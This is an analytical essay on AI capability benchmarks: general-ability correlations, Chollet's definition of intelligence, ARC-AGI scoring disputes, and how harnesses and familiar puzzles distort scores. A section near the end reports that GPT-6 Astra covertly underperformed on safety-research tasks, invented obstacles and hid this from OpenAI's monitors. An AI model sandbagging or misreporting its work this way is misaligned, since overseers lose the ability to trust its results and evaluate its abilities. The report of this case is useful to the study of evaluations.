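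Kearns tested whether model size explains the agreement between tasks, using 4,395 models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that includes tracking shuffled objects and recognising sarcasm. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the score predicted from each model's size. Size therefore explains part of the agreement, but much of it remains.

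Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor is mainly a stand-in for size. An ordinary factor analysis found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared, and model size accounted for 47% of the differences in that factor. Kearns then proposed the *structured capabilities model*, in which size influences several abilities and those abilities, plus measurement error, produce the scores. If a model has *n* parameters, each ability equals

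*w* log *n* + ε,

where *w* is how strongly size affects that ability and ε is the part size doesn't explain. This model also uses an S-shaped curve to relate abilities to scores, because scores can't go above 100%. The dominant factor gave way to three substantial ones, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. They roughly correspond to simple counting and parsing, common-sense judgement, and keeping track of many steps.

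However, Kearns also fitted a version with the S-shaped curve but without size, and its three main factors had almost the same shares (41%, 37% and 14%). The curve seems to have split the dominant factor, and adding size made little difference. The structured model predicted scores on unseen tasks with a lower average error than a rival method (1.16 compared with 1.47), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

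Bigger models may do better on everything because they have more of some broad ability. If so, size is not a rival explanation to general ability, and subtracting the effect of size would remove part of the ability researchers are looking for.

Krakauer did a similar check for release date, using 19 models with scores on five benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, MATH (competition problems), HumanEval (coding) and GPQA Diamond. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance. After Krakauer subtracted the trend over time from each benchmark's scores, the first component still accounted for 77%, and all the correlations between benchmarks remained positive. Newer models tend to do better on all five benchmarks, but among models of the same age, those that do better on one benchmark also tend to do better on the others.

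### Is the general factor getting weaker?

Krakauer also reports that the first component's share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% for those released in the following six months. On a set of four benchmarks, it fell to 64% among models released since September 2024. Krakauer attributes the decline to developers first taking the same approach, building larger models, and then starting to specialise in areas such as step-by-step reasoning and coding.

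This is plausible, but there is little data to support it. The 92% and 77% each come from only seven models, and the 64% comes from four models on four benchmarks, which is too few for a significance test. Krakauer presents the possible second factor as unconfirmed. The drop could also be a result of rising scores. The average on the five benchmarks rose from 59% to 80% between the first two periods, and when models all score near the top of a test, their scores correlate less even if their abilities are as closely linked as before.

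Krakauer then removed the first component. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, which Krakauer interprets as trade-offs between skills. But removing the component would produce most of this pattern even without trade-offs. When five benchmarks have nearly equal weights, removing the first component is almost the same as subtracting each model's average score. A model that scores above its own average on some tests has to score below it on others, so the correlations must average about −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25. The positive correlations are more interesting. MATH correlated with GPQA Diamond (0.59) and GSM8K with HumanEval (0.53), which may mean that hard reasoning and routine problem-solving are partly separate.

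### One ability or many separate efforts

Epoch AI's Burnham describes two possible worlds. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things. Ordinary benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

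AI has produced examples of both narrow and general ability. AlphaGo played Go at a superhuman level but could do nothing else. Early large language models were trained only to predict text, but they overtook specialised systems on many language tasks. Burnham sees Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on coding agents didn't also make Claude exceptional at advanced maths.

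Experiments with extra training give mixed evidence. In Spiesberger and colleagues' experiment, practice on story-reasoning questions didn't carry over to detective puzzles, which is what the contingent view predicts. But when Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt gave models equal practice for every benchmark, the benchmarks agreed more about which models were best. If the agreement came only from developers preparing their models for every test, equal practice should have weakened it. The result favours some common cause, though that cause could be model size rather than a single ability.

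The shortage of independent models makes these questions harder to settle. Some of Epoch AI's correlations are between benchmarks with only five models in common. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would have a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. Chance can't explain why so many pairs agree, but it makes small differences between their correlations unreliable. Large samples also contain less information than their size suggests if many of the models are variants of one another. Desai and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole model families, of which they had 31.

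### Data that would separate the explanations

Each explanation makes a prediction that researchers could test:

| Explanation | Prediction | Useful data |
|---|---|---|
| One broad ability | Improving one skill also improves seemingly unrelated ones | Scores on many tests before and after training a model on a single skill |
| Size and release date | Correlations mostly disappear among models of the same size and age | Dozens of similar-sized models from different developers, all released within a few months |
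| Developers improve every tested skill | Skills that nobody trains for lag behind | Secret tests of unusual skills |
| Too few independent models | The pattern changes when one family of models is left out | One model per family, with the analysis repeated without each family in turn |

Krakauer still found the first component after removing the time trend, and dropping any one model changed its direction by less than six degrees. Kearns still found correlations after removing the effect of model size. Size alone, age alone or one odd model is therefore unlikely to have produced the whole pattern. But neither study removed size and age together, and neither can distinguish a broad ability from broad effort by developers.

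Unusual tests could help with that, and puzzle tests are natural candidates as long as developers haven't trained for them. But Burnham points out that outsiders can't be sure which tests are unusual for a model, because they don't know what was in its training data. People also pay more attention to new benchmarks on which the top models do badly, so the best-known benchmarks may give a misleading picture of how well abilities carry over.

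Training experiments avoid much of this uncertainty because researchers choose what to train the model on. They could train copies of one model on coding, law or chess, using the same amount of computing power for each, then test every copy on all three subjects and on others that none was trained on. If the copy trained on chess also became better at law, that would be much stronger evidence of a shared ability than another high correlation between benchmarks.

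## Puzzle tests and the idea of measuring intelligence by novelty

Outsiders usually don't know what a commercial model was trained on, so the makers of puzzle tests try to invent tasks that no model could have been trained on. François Chollet, the creator of ARC-AGI, made the best-known argument for this approach in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs ARC-AGI.

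### Chollet's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. With enough training data or built-in knowledge, developers can buy skill at almost any task.
2. Skill at a task is therefore not enough to show that a system is intelligent.
3. Intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills.
4. A test of intelligence must therefore control for what the test taker already knew and had practised.

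A program can become skilled at a narrow task by storing a huge number of past cases and copying the answer from the most similar one. Chollet cites OpenAI Five as one example. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of the video game Dota 2 and beat the world champions. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found within days reliable ways to win.

Some skills may be too broad to teach through examples alone, though. Nobody can collect examples of everything a research chemist will run into, so a system that does the whole job well may have had to learn to adapt. Its score alone doesn't show whether it did. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that developers are still training skills one field at a time, because today's reasoning models do best where they know the subject and where the training process could check their answers.

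Saying that skill isn't intelligence can also sound like moving the goalposts. Chess seemed to require intelligence until a computer beat the world champion, and then critics decided that it didn't. Chollet replies that the mistake was to assume it did. A person must use a general ability to learn to play chess well, whereas a chess program's skill comes from its programmers' intelligence. This is a good answer about chess, but the complaint still has some force against ARC-AGI, because the foundation calls the gap it measures "definitionally a moving target" and builds a harder test when models catch up.

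Chollet also gives a formula for intelligence. Leaving out the weights for how much each task matters, it averages this quantity over a range of tasks:

skill × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience).

*Generalisation difficulty* is roughly the share of the solution that the training examples don't reveal. Suppose two systems start with prior knowledge of 0.2 and reach the same skill at the same task. The first needs experience of 0.3 and the second needs 0.8, so their denominators are 0.5 and 1.0. The first counts as twice as intelligent on this task. Chollet defines these quantities by the lengths of the shortest computer programs that produce the required output. No general method can find those programs, so ARC-AGI doesn't calculate these quantities.

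*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it. An elderly mathematician may pick up new skills slowly and still find brilliant proofs. Chollet claims only that his definition helps researchers build tests, not that it is the one true definition. That is a fair reply, but it means a high score could at most support a claim that a system learns efficiently, and people mean more than that when they call someone intelligent.

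The last step raises the question of which new tasks to use. Some researchers have proposed a universal measure that covers every possible environment. Chollet objects that if every possible problem counts equally, no method of solving problems is better than any other on average. A universal measure can avoid this by giving simpler environments more weight, but that weighting is also a choice about which tasks matter. Human intelligence is specialised too. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a scatter of points but bad at finding the longest one, though the two tasks look similar.

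Chollet therefore chose tasks that suit people and depend only on *core knowledge*, the basic ideas that developmental psychologists think humans have from birth or very early childhood. These include counting, simple geometry, and the ideas that objects persist and collide and that some things pursue goals. Chollet acknowledges that a test like this measures a humanlike form of intelligence.

Controlling for experience is harder, as Gemini 3's familiarity with ARC-AGI's colour code showed. Test makers can try to make the problems new, but they can't measure the model's experience and divide by it.

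### ARC-AGI-1 and 2

ARC-AGI-1, released in 2019, has 1,000 puzzles, of which Chollet kept 200 private. The grids can be up to 30 cells on each side, with ten colours, and a puzzle usually has about three examples. Here is a simpler one invented for illustration, in which R, G and B are red, green and blue cells and the dots are empty:

```
Example 1           Example 2           Test
R . .    . . .      . . G    . . .      R . .    ? ? ?
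. . . →  . . .      . B . →  . . .      . . . →  ? ? ?
. . .    R . .      . . .    . B G      B . .    ? ? ?
```

In the first example, the red cell might have moved down two rows, or the whole grid might have flipped upside down. The second example rules out both. A flip would leave the blue cell in the middle row, and a move of two rows would push it off the grid. The simplest remaining rule is that coloured cells fall until something stops them. In the test grid, the blue cell is already at the bottom, so the red one lands on top of it, in the middle row. Neither example contains two cells in the same column, so the solver has to supply the idea that one solid object can't fall through another. The solver must get all nine cells right to get the mark.

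Chollet listed several weaknesses of the test in 2019. Nobody had measured how far each puzzle required the solver to generalise, or established that scores predicted anything outside the test. The puzzles might also overlap enough to allow shortcuts. That worry was reasonable, because the winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles with a program that tried combinations of handwritten grid operations.

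ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but required more steps and rules that interact. People take about 300 seconds to solve one of its puzzles, compared with 30 for the earlier version. The foundation tested the puzzles on more than 400 people to make sure every puzzle was solvable, but that doesn't mean most people can solve each one. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* discusses why only two to five of nine people found the intended solution. One possibility is that some puzzles have other reasonable answers.

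### Games without instructions

Models became good at these puzzles, perhaps helped by training on many similar ones, so the foundation changed the format. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small video games, of which 25 are public and 110 are held out. Half of the held-out games are for testing commercial models, whose developers could in principle record the games, and the other half are for a competition with tighter security.

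The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The available actions vary by game and can include five keys, an undo command and selecting a cell. The prompt tells the player to win but not how, so the player must experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

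The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable objects such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked each new game against the others by comparing the programs needed to solve them. If one program can solve two games and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solvers combined, the games are probably too similar.

This check is quite lenient. Suppose the shortest solver for each of two games is 100 lines long. A 120-line program that solves both is only 40% shorter than the separate solvers' 200 lines, so the games pass, even though their solutions may share 80 lines. If the shortest solvers are 150 and 50 lines long, the games can't fail, because any program that solves both must have at least 150 lines. The check therefore catches near-copies but not games that share most of their ideas. The foundation also guards against overlap by giving the held-out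 games mechanics that mostly don't appear in the public ones.

Another check keeps players from winning by luck. A program that presses buttons at random must not solve a level more than once in 10,000 tries, except on the opening levels, which serve as tutorials. On the public game ls20, random play wins the opening level once in 355 tries.

### Trying the games on people

The foundation paid members of the public in San Francisco $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. About ten people tried each game, without having seen it before. A game could enter the benchmark only if at least two of them completed every level. The typical attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

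ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) has the headline "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The two numbers measure different things. The 100% means that each game was finished by some people, though no single person had to finish them all. The 0.26% is an efficiency score for individual models.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people finished the game in 145 of 342 plays (42%) across the 25 public games. All 10 players finished the easiest game, but only 2 of 12 finished sp80 and 2 of 14 finished bp35. The held-out games are harder, so the completion rate is probably lower for them. A typical participant would therefore score well below 100%.

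Requiring two solvers also lets in some games that most people can't finish. If only one person in five can finish a game, there is still a 62% chance that at least two of ten will. Meeting the rule is good evidence that people can finish a game without special training, but "easy for humans" is too strong a description of games like sp80.

### The action-efficiency score

ARC-AGI-3 scores a model on how many actions it takes as well as how many levels it finishes. If the human baseline for level *l* is *h*<sub>l</sub> actions and the model finishes in *a*<sub>l</sub>, the level score is

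*S*<sub>l</sub> = min(1.15, (*h*<sub>l</sub>/*a*<sub>l</sub>)²).

An unfinished level scores 0. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on, because the early levels are meant to be easy. For a model that finishes *k* of a game's *n* levels, the game score is the smaller of

(1*S*<sub>1</sub> + 2*S*<sub>2</sub> + … + *kS*<sub>k</sub>)/(1 + 2 + … + *n*) and (1 + 2 + … + *k*)/(1 + 2 + … + *n*).

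The second expression is a cap that stops a model from making up for unfinished levels by playing the others very fast. The benchmark score is the average over all the games.

Suppose a game has five levels, each with a human baseline of 10 actions. (Real games have more levels, but the arithmetic is the same.)

| Level | Model's actions | Level score | Weight | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
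| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.0625 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 5 | Not finished | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 2.5 and the weights to 15, so the model scores 16.7%, although it finished four of the five levels. If only finishing counted, it would score 80% with equal weights or 66.7% with these weights. Taking its actions into account without squaring would give 30%.

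The formula in the foundation's paper applies the cap on each level before squaring, which would allow a level score of 1.15², or about 1.32, but the paper's text gives the maximum as 115%. ARC Prize's current documentation, *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, also caps each level's score at 1.15. The difference affects only models that beat the human baseline, so it doesn't change the example.

Counting actions lets researchers compare people and machines without comparing brains with computer chips. It also penalises a system that tries everything until something works. However, only moves in the game count, so a model can think for any length of time between them. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, one run on the 55 games for commercial models cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. A human tester cost about $13 per attempt before bonuses. That run scored 99.9%, although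 the foundation had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI.

### Disputes over the score

Critics objected to the squared penalty soon after the release. A model that finishes all five levels with twice the human number of actions scores 25%, while one that plays the first three levels as efficiently as people and then gets stuck scores 40%. These scores will mislead readers who want to know how many of the games a model can finish.

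The foundation squares the ratio because it thinks half marks are too generous for taking twice as many actions, and because it wants to separate nearly human performance from much worse performance. It based the formula on a measure of how efficiently robots navigate, which doesn't square the ratio. There is no natural answer to how much an extra action should lower the score. The penalty is reasonable for ranking models, but readers also need the share of levels finished.

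The weights can also make the score much lower than the share of levels finished, even for an efficient player. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes an agent that finished 143 of the 183 levels in the public games, or 78%. On the typical level it finished, it took 23% fewer actions than the human baseline, but it scored 59.4% overall. Players have to play the levels in order, so the levels it missed were the late ones, which count the most.

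Critics also pointed out that the prompt instructs people and models to win but not to save actions, and that people earned bonuses for finishing games, not for using fewer actions. The comparison is fair in that neither people nor models were told how the scoring works, but a player who experiments freely because extra actions seem to carry no penalty will look less intelligent than a cautious one.

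The original human baseline was also a problem because it compared models with unusually good human results. For each level, the foundation used the second-lowest number of actions that any participant had needed. On at least one level, an unlucky early choice could also make the lowest number of actions impossible to achieve. And because a level could score at most 100%, a player who needed more actions than the baseline on one level would get less than full marks for the game, even if they needed fewer on every other level.

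The foundation changed both rules on April 14, 2026, about three weeks after the release. The baseline is now the median player among those who finished the level, or the slower of the middle two if an even number finished. If the second-best player took 10 actions and the median player took 15, a model that took 20 would have scored 25% under the old rule and would score 56% under the new one.

The foundation also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%. Suppose a model plays the first four levels of a five-level game in 9 actions each and the last in 11, against a baseline of 10. Its game score would be 94% under the old cap and 100% under the new one, because the extra credit from the first four levels makes up for the last. Together, the two changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point, because most models were still failing nearly everything.

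The new baseline makes no difference on levels that only two or three people finished, since the median player is then also the second best. This was the case for the final level, which has the largest weight, in five of the 25 public games. People who finish a hard level are also likely to be better than the average participant, so a model that matches their median has outperformed a typical participant.

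Another dispute is over how well models perceive the game. People see it as a picture, while a model may receive it as 4,096 numbers. The foundation argues that this format isn't what holds models back. With a harness built by researchers at Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game while receiving the screens in the same format. But that harness let the model process the screens with code, which may have helped it make sense of the numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend mainly on perception rather than planning. If so, a low score may reflect trouble seeing the game more than trouble learning it, which is the construct-irrelevant variance Messick warned about.

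### Puzzles with adjustable difficulty

Some puzzle tests let the tester make the same kind of problem harder in small steps. In a logic puzzle about who lives in which house, three houses with three sets of facts, such as the owners' names, pets and drinks, have (3!)³, or 216, possible arrangements. Five houses with five sets of facts have (5!)⁵, or about 25 billion. The tester can find the size at which a model starts to fail, as a well-known study did with the Tower of Hanoi, and can add larger puzzles when models improve. But a larger puzzle also takes longer to write out and gives the model more chances to slip, so failing it may not be a failure of reasoning. Chollet also distrusts puzzles generated by a program, because developers can use the program to make practice material, as they can with GSM-Symbolic's templates. ARC-AGI-3's designers likewise avoid games that get harder just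 by getting bigger. Existing games can have difficulty settings too. According to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page, which lists that researcher's reports, leading models win the card game Slay the Spire over 90% of the time at its easiest setting and up to 20% at its hardest. But the game is popular, so models may already know a lot about it.

### Learning over repeated plays

Epoch AI's EBR-bench measures learning by having a model repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a fairly obscure board game about exploring a wilderness, played almost entirely with cards. Unlike in ARC-AGI-3, the model gets the full rulebook. It plays an introductory section ten times, taking notes as it goes, and its score is the better of its last two plays. The maximum is 21 objectives.

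When the benchmark came out in July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported that models hardly improved even over 30 plays. Newer models had higher scores than older ones, but only because they started out better. Giving them an experienced player's advice added just 2 to 3.5 objectives, so they also had trouble playing well when they didn't have to discover the strategy themselves. (A more detailed guide later helped them more.)

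To separate learning from starting skill, Epoch AI now compares a model's score after ten plays with its score in a separate run of two. A model that completes 12 objectives in the ten-play run and 7 in the two-play run has a learning gain of 5. This measure is closer to Chollet's definition than an ordinary score is, because it accounts for what the model could already do. But a model that completes 19 objectives in the two-play run can gain at most 2, however well it learns.

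Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that since the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, leading models have on average beaten the median human and occasionally matched the best one, who achieved all 21 objectives. Claude Opus 5.5 gained 5 objectives from the extra plays in one setting, and other leading models gained 2 to 3. The 13 human players came from the benchmark makers' personal and professional networks, so they don't represent the general public. Their results also can't be compared exactly with the models' learning gains, because a person can't start again without remembering the earlier plays.

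GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one powerful card, which Epoch AI has since banned. The best human player had used the card too, and Epoch AI accepts that the strategy was legitimate. Finding the strategy quickly might count as efficient learning under Chollet's definition. But the card let players avoid much of the planning that the benchmark was supposed to test. Since the ban, a high score again requires a model to learn those parts of the game.

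## What a failed test shows and what a passed test shows

A model that loses at Earthborne Rangers may be unable to plan, or it may have planned well but lost its notes when the software ran out of room. A model that wins may have learned the game or just found one powerful card. Linguists and psychologists distinguish *competence*, the ability someone has, from *performance*, what they do on a particular occasion. Noam Chomsky made the distinction famous in the 1960s. For example, a speaker who knows English grammar still garbles sentences when tired.

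Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some ability. Models with the ability pass the test 90% of the time, and models without it pass 10% of the time. If the model fails, the tester should lower that estimate to 10%, but only to 38% if the test software makes half of the able models that would otherwise have passed fail. If the model passes, the tester should raise the estimate to 90%, but only to 64% if practice on similar questions lets half of the models without the ability pass.

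### Apple's puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before answering. They used puzzles that testers can make harder in steps. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, and the models had to list every move.

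Reasoning models beat ordinary ones on puzzles of medium difficulty, but both kinds failed completely once the puzzles passed a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. Models that were given the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi still failed at about the same number of disks. The researchers took these results as evidence of basic limits in how such models reason.

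The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* by Alex Lawsen, who listed Claude Opus as a co-author and later described the paper as a joke that contained mistakes. Two of its objections are still serious. The paper argues that long solutions don't fit in the space a model has for its answer, and that some models stopped listing moves because the list was getting too long. It also objects to the river-crossing puzzle, in which pairs of people have to cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the Apple team counted the models' answers to those versions as failures.

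The objection about unsolvable puzzles is correct, but the objection about space explains failures only on the largest towers. The models had up to 64,000 tokens (pieces of words) for their reasoning and answer. At about 10 tokens per move, thirteen disks need over 80,000 tokens, which exceeds that limit. But success had already fallen to about zero by ten disks, which need only about 10,000 tokens, or 20,000 if the model lists the moves once in its reasoning and again in its answer.

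A small, steady rate of slips could explain much of what remains:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect list if 99% of moves are right | If 99.9% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

A model that understands the puzzle and gets 99% of its moves right would therefore appear to collapse between seven and ten disks. This assumes that slips are independent and that the model never notices one. An explanation based on slips also fits the finding that knowing the method didn't help. But whether or not slips count as a failure of reasoning, they matter to anyone who wants a model to carry out a thousand steps without supervision.

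Lawsen's reply also reported that models did well at 15 disks when asked for a short program that prints the moves. That avoids the problem of length, but the program is a standard textbook exercise, so a model could pass by remembering it.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, repeated the experiments in July 2025. Models still struggled at around eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi, even when they could solve it a few moves at a time. They solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed. This is less impressive than it sounds, because that many pairs need a boat with at least four places, and with such a boat one repeated pattern of trips works for any number. Some failures on small, solvable puzzles also remain unexplained. In the Apple study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make up to 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but no more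 than five in a river crossing that takes 11. The Apple team suggested that the model had seen few such river crossings in training.

### How ARC-AGI-3 fell

The same argument arose a year later over ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions. When the test came out in March 2026, no leading model scored above 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness.

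| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Developer's own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

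The scores up to September come from the ARC Prize Foundation. For the later models, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the scores under the standard harness, and ARC Prize's *Results* gives the higher ones. (Fable's 97.7% presumably comes from Anthropic's own settings, since Faisal reports that its 81.2% is the best score under the standard harness.)

In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* tried to explain why models were doing so badly, using 160 replays. AI agents compared the replays with a correct strategy for each game, and a person then checked the findings. The most common failure was to notice what a button did without working out what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 learned within six moves that one key rotated a container and another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two actions to copy the target picture. Models also mistook the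 games for ones they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger or Breakout, and wasted moves testing the wrong rules.

The two models failed differently. Opus 4.7 settled quickly on a theory, often a wrong one, and stuck to it. GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea but kept returning to other possibilities instead of acting on it. The foundation diagnosed this as difficulty compressing observations into a theory. Two months later, OpenAI proposed a simpler explanation for some of its models' trouble.

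### The two settings

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (late July 2026) argues that the official harness understated what GPT-5.6 Sol could do. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and its brief notes on them, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest part.

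OpenAI changed both. It kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next, and when the record grew too long, it had the model summarise the game so far, which is called *compaction*. Its own products already worked this way. With these changes, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote roughly a sixth as much text. Sol also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

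This is strong evidence that the original score understated Sol's ability, because the model and the games were the same. It also casts doubt on part of the May diagnosis, because a model that loses its reasoning after every move can be expected to keep reopening questions, as GPT-5.5 did. Forgetting doesn't explain as well why Opus 4.7 tended to cling to a wrong theory.

Even with its memory restored, Sol scored below the 48% that OpenAI estimated the average human tester would score on the public games, so the settings didn't explain the whole gap. The result also didn't show that Sol was better than Opus 5. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5 earned its score on the held-out games, which are harder. Under the official harness, Sol had scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the held-out games. If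 the new settings raised both scores in the same proportion, Sol would have scored about 22% on the held-out games.

Astra's results provide more evidence that the standard harness penalises private thinking. ARC Prize tested the model at six levels of reasoning effort. With OpenAI's settings, every score was between 96.7% and 99.9%. Under the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% at the maximum level, 17.5% at the low level and 35.2% with reasoning switched off. It may have done better with no reasoning than with a little because a model without private reasoning does its thinking in the visible reply, which the standard harness keeps.

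### The case for one harness

The foundation made this choice because it wanted to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, with the same instructions and no special tools. It also believes that a truly general system shouldn't need people to build it a special harness for each new task. The standard harness does let a model remember things. According to the prompt in *ARC-AGI-3*, the model's entire reply will be carried over to the next turn, so the model can write down information it will need later.

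Whether the standard harness hides an ability or tests one depends on what the test is meant to measure. Deciding what to write down is a skill, and Astra was much better at it than earlier models. It invented a shorthand for each game, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a planned series of changes to coloured mechanisms. If learning a new game includes keeping useful notes, a model that fails for lack of notes has failed part of the test. But the people who set the human baseline didn't have to rely on notes, because they kept their memories between moves. The harness that keeps a model's reasoning therefore seems fairer for comparing models with people.

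Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's point. According to The Decoder, he still rules out harnesses made for a particular benchmark but allows general settings that every customer can use. Companies' settings differ, so comparisons between their models become less exact, but Chollet considers that acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. The foundation now publishes both scores.

The choice also affects which model comes first. Of the three most recent models in the table, Fable 5.2 leads by 11 points under the standard harness, while GPT-6.2 Astra leads by about two points with the developers' own settings. ARC-AGI-3 is saturated with those settings but still separates the models under the standard harness.

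Another rule could hide the ability of a model that starts slowly. To save money, the foundation stops a model that uses five times the human baseline number of actions on a level. The model then also loses its chance at the later levels, which count for more. The foundation considers the effect on scores negligible because a level finished that slowly would earn at most 4% of its marks, but that figure leaves out the later levels. Suppose a model takes 60 actions on the first level of a five-level game, against a baseline of 10, and would have played the other four as efficiently as people do. It would score 93.5% without the limit and 0% with it. Nobody has published how often this happens, and a model that struggles with an easy first level may well struggle with the rest.

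### Underperformance on purpose

A model can also perform below its ability because of the task's purpose. Researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test *sandbagging*. Better memory settings wouldn't fix it, since the problem is the model's behaviour, not the harness.

OpenAI reported a possible case in November 2026, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Staff had noticed GPT-6 Astra dropping solutions that worked and inventing obstacles when they asked it to help with some kinds of safety research. They gave it matched coding tasks that differed in their stated purpose. Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when the stated purpose was to make models more capable, and about 10% when it was safety research. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference.

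Without the matched tasks, the 10% would have looked like an ordinary limit on Astra's skill. Astra completed well over a third fewer items than it could have and did not disclose this, and OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed it. The problem was associated with ethical doubts about the work, such as teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI accepts that openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right. It is less certain that "deliberate" is the right word, since the gap grew during reinforcement learning and OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

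This kind of failure is a particular problem for tests of dangerous abilities, because when a model does badly at a hacking test, the tester wants to conclude that it can't hack. A comparison like OpenAI's can reveal underperformance that depends on the stated purpose, but not underperformance that is the same in both conditions.

### Passing because the puzzles are familiar

*ARC-AGI-3* gives evidence that models had absorbed data from the earlier ARC puzzles. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it sent the grids as numbers and didn't mention ARC or colours. The model's reasoning still referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours ARC assigns to those numbers. Someone who guessed that the numbers stood for colours, then picked two different colours at random from a list of ten, would get both right about once in 90 tries.

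Gemini 3's training data almost certainly included ARC material. This is neither surprising nor cheating, because ARC-AGI-2 comes with 1,000 public training puzzles and the colour code is widely available online. The model's familiarity with the code doesn't establish that it was trained on enough puzzles to affect its score, let alone on any private ones.

The foundation's larger claim is that models have practised on so many machine-made look-alikes that they have little left to work out during the test, even on private puzzles. Two contest results suggest that such practice helps. The 2025 winners, a team from the chip company NVIDIA, trained a model of only 4 billion parameters on artificial puzzles, then trained it further during the test. It scored 24% on the private set of ARC-AGI-2, at about $0.20 per puzzle according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). In 2026, Faisal reports, a model with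 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.7% on the contest's public leaderboard. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, a general-purpose model about 350 times as large, scored 42.4% when the foundation tested it. The tiny model presumably can't do much besides grid puzzles, so a score in that range is weak evidence that a system can handle novelty in general.

Changing the format is another check. In November, the model Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. A person who did well on the grid puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 would probably not do so badly on the games in ARC-AGI-3. Heavy practice on the older format could explain the gap, but so could real skill at static puzzles without the ability to explore, or problems with the harness.

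### Passing because of the harness

A harness made for particular games can raise a model's scores on them without making it better at anything else. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tried them on the rest. The Duke University harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score to 97.1% on a variant of one game, tr87, but the model scored 0% on another, bp35, with or without the harness.

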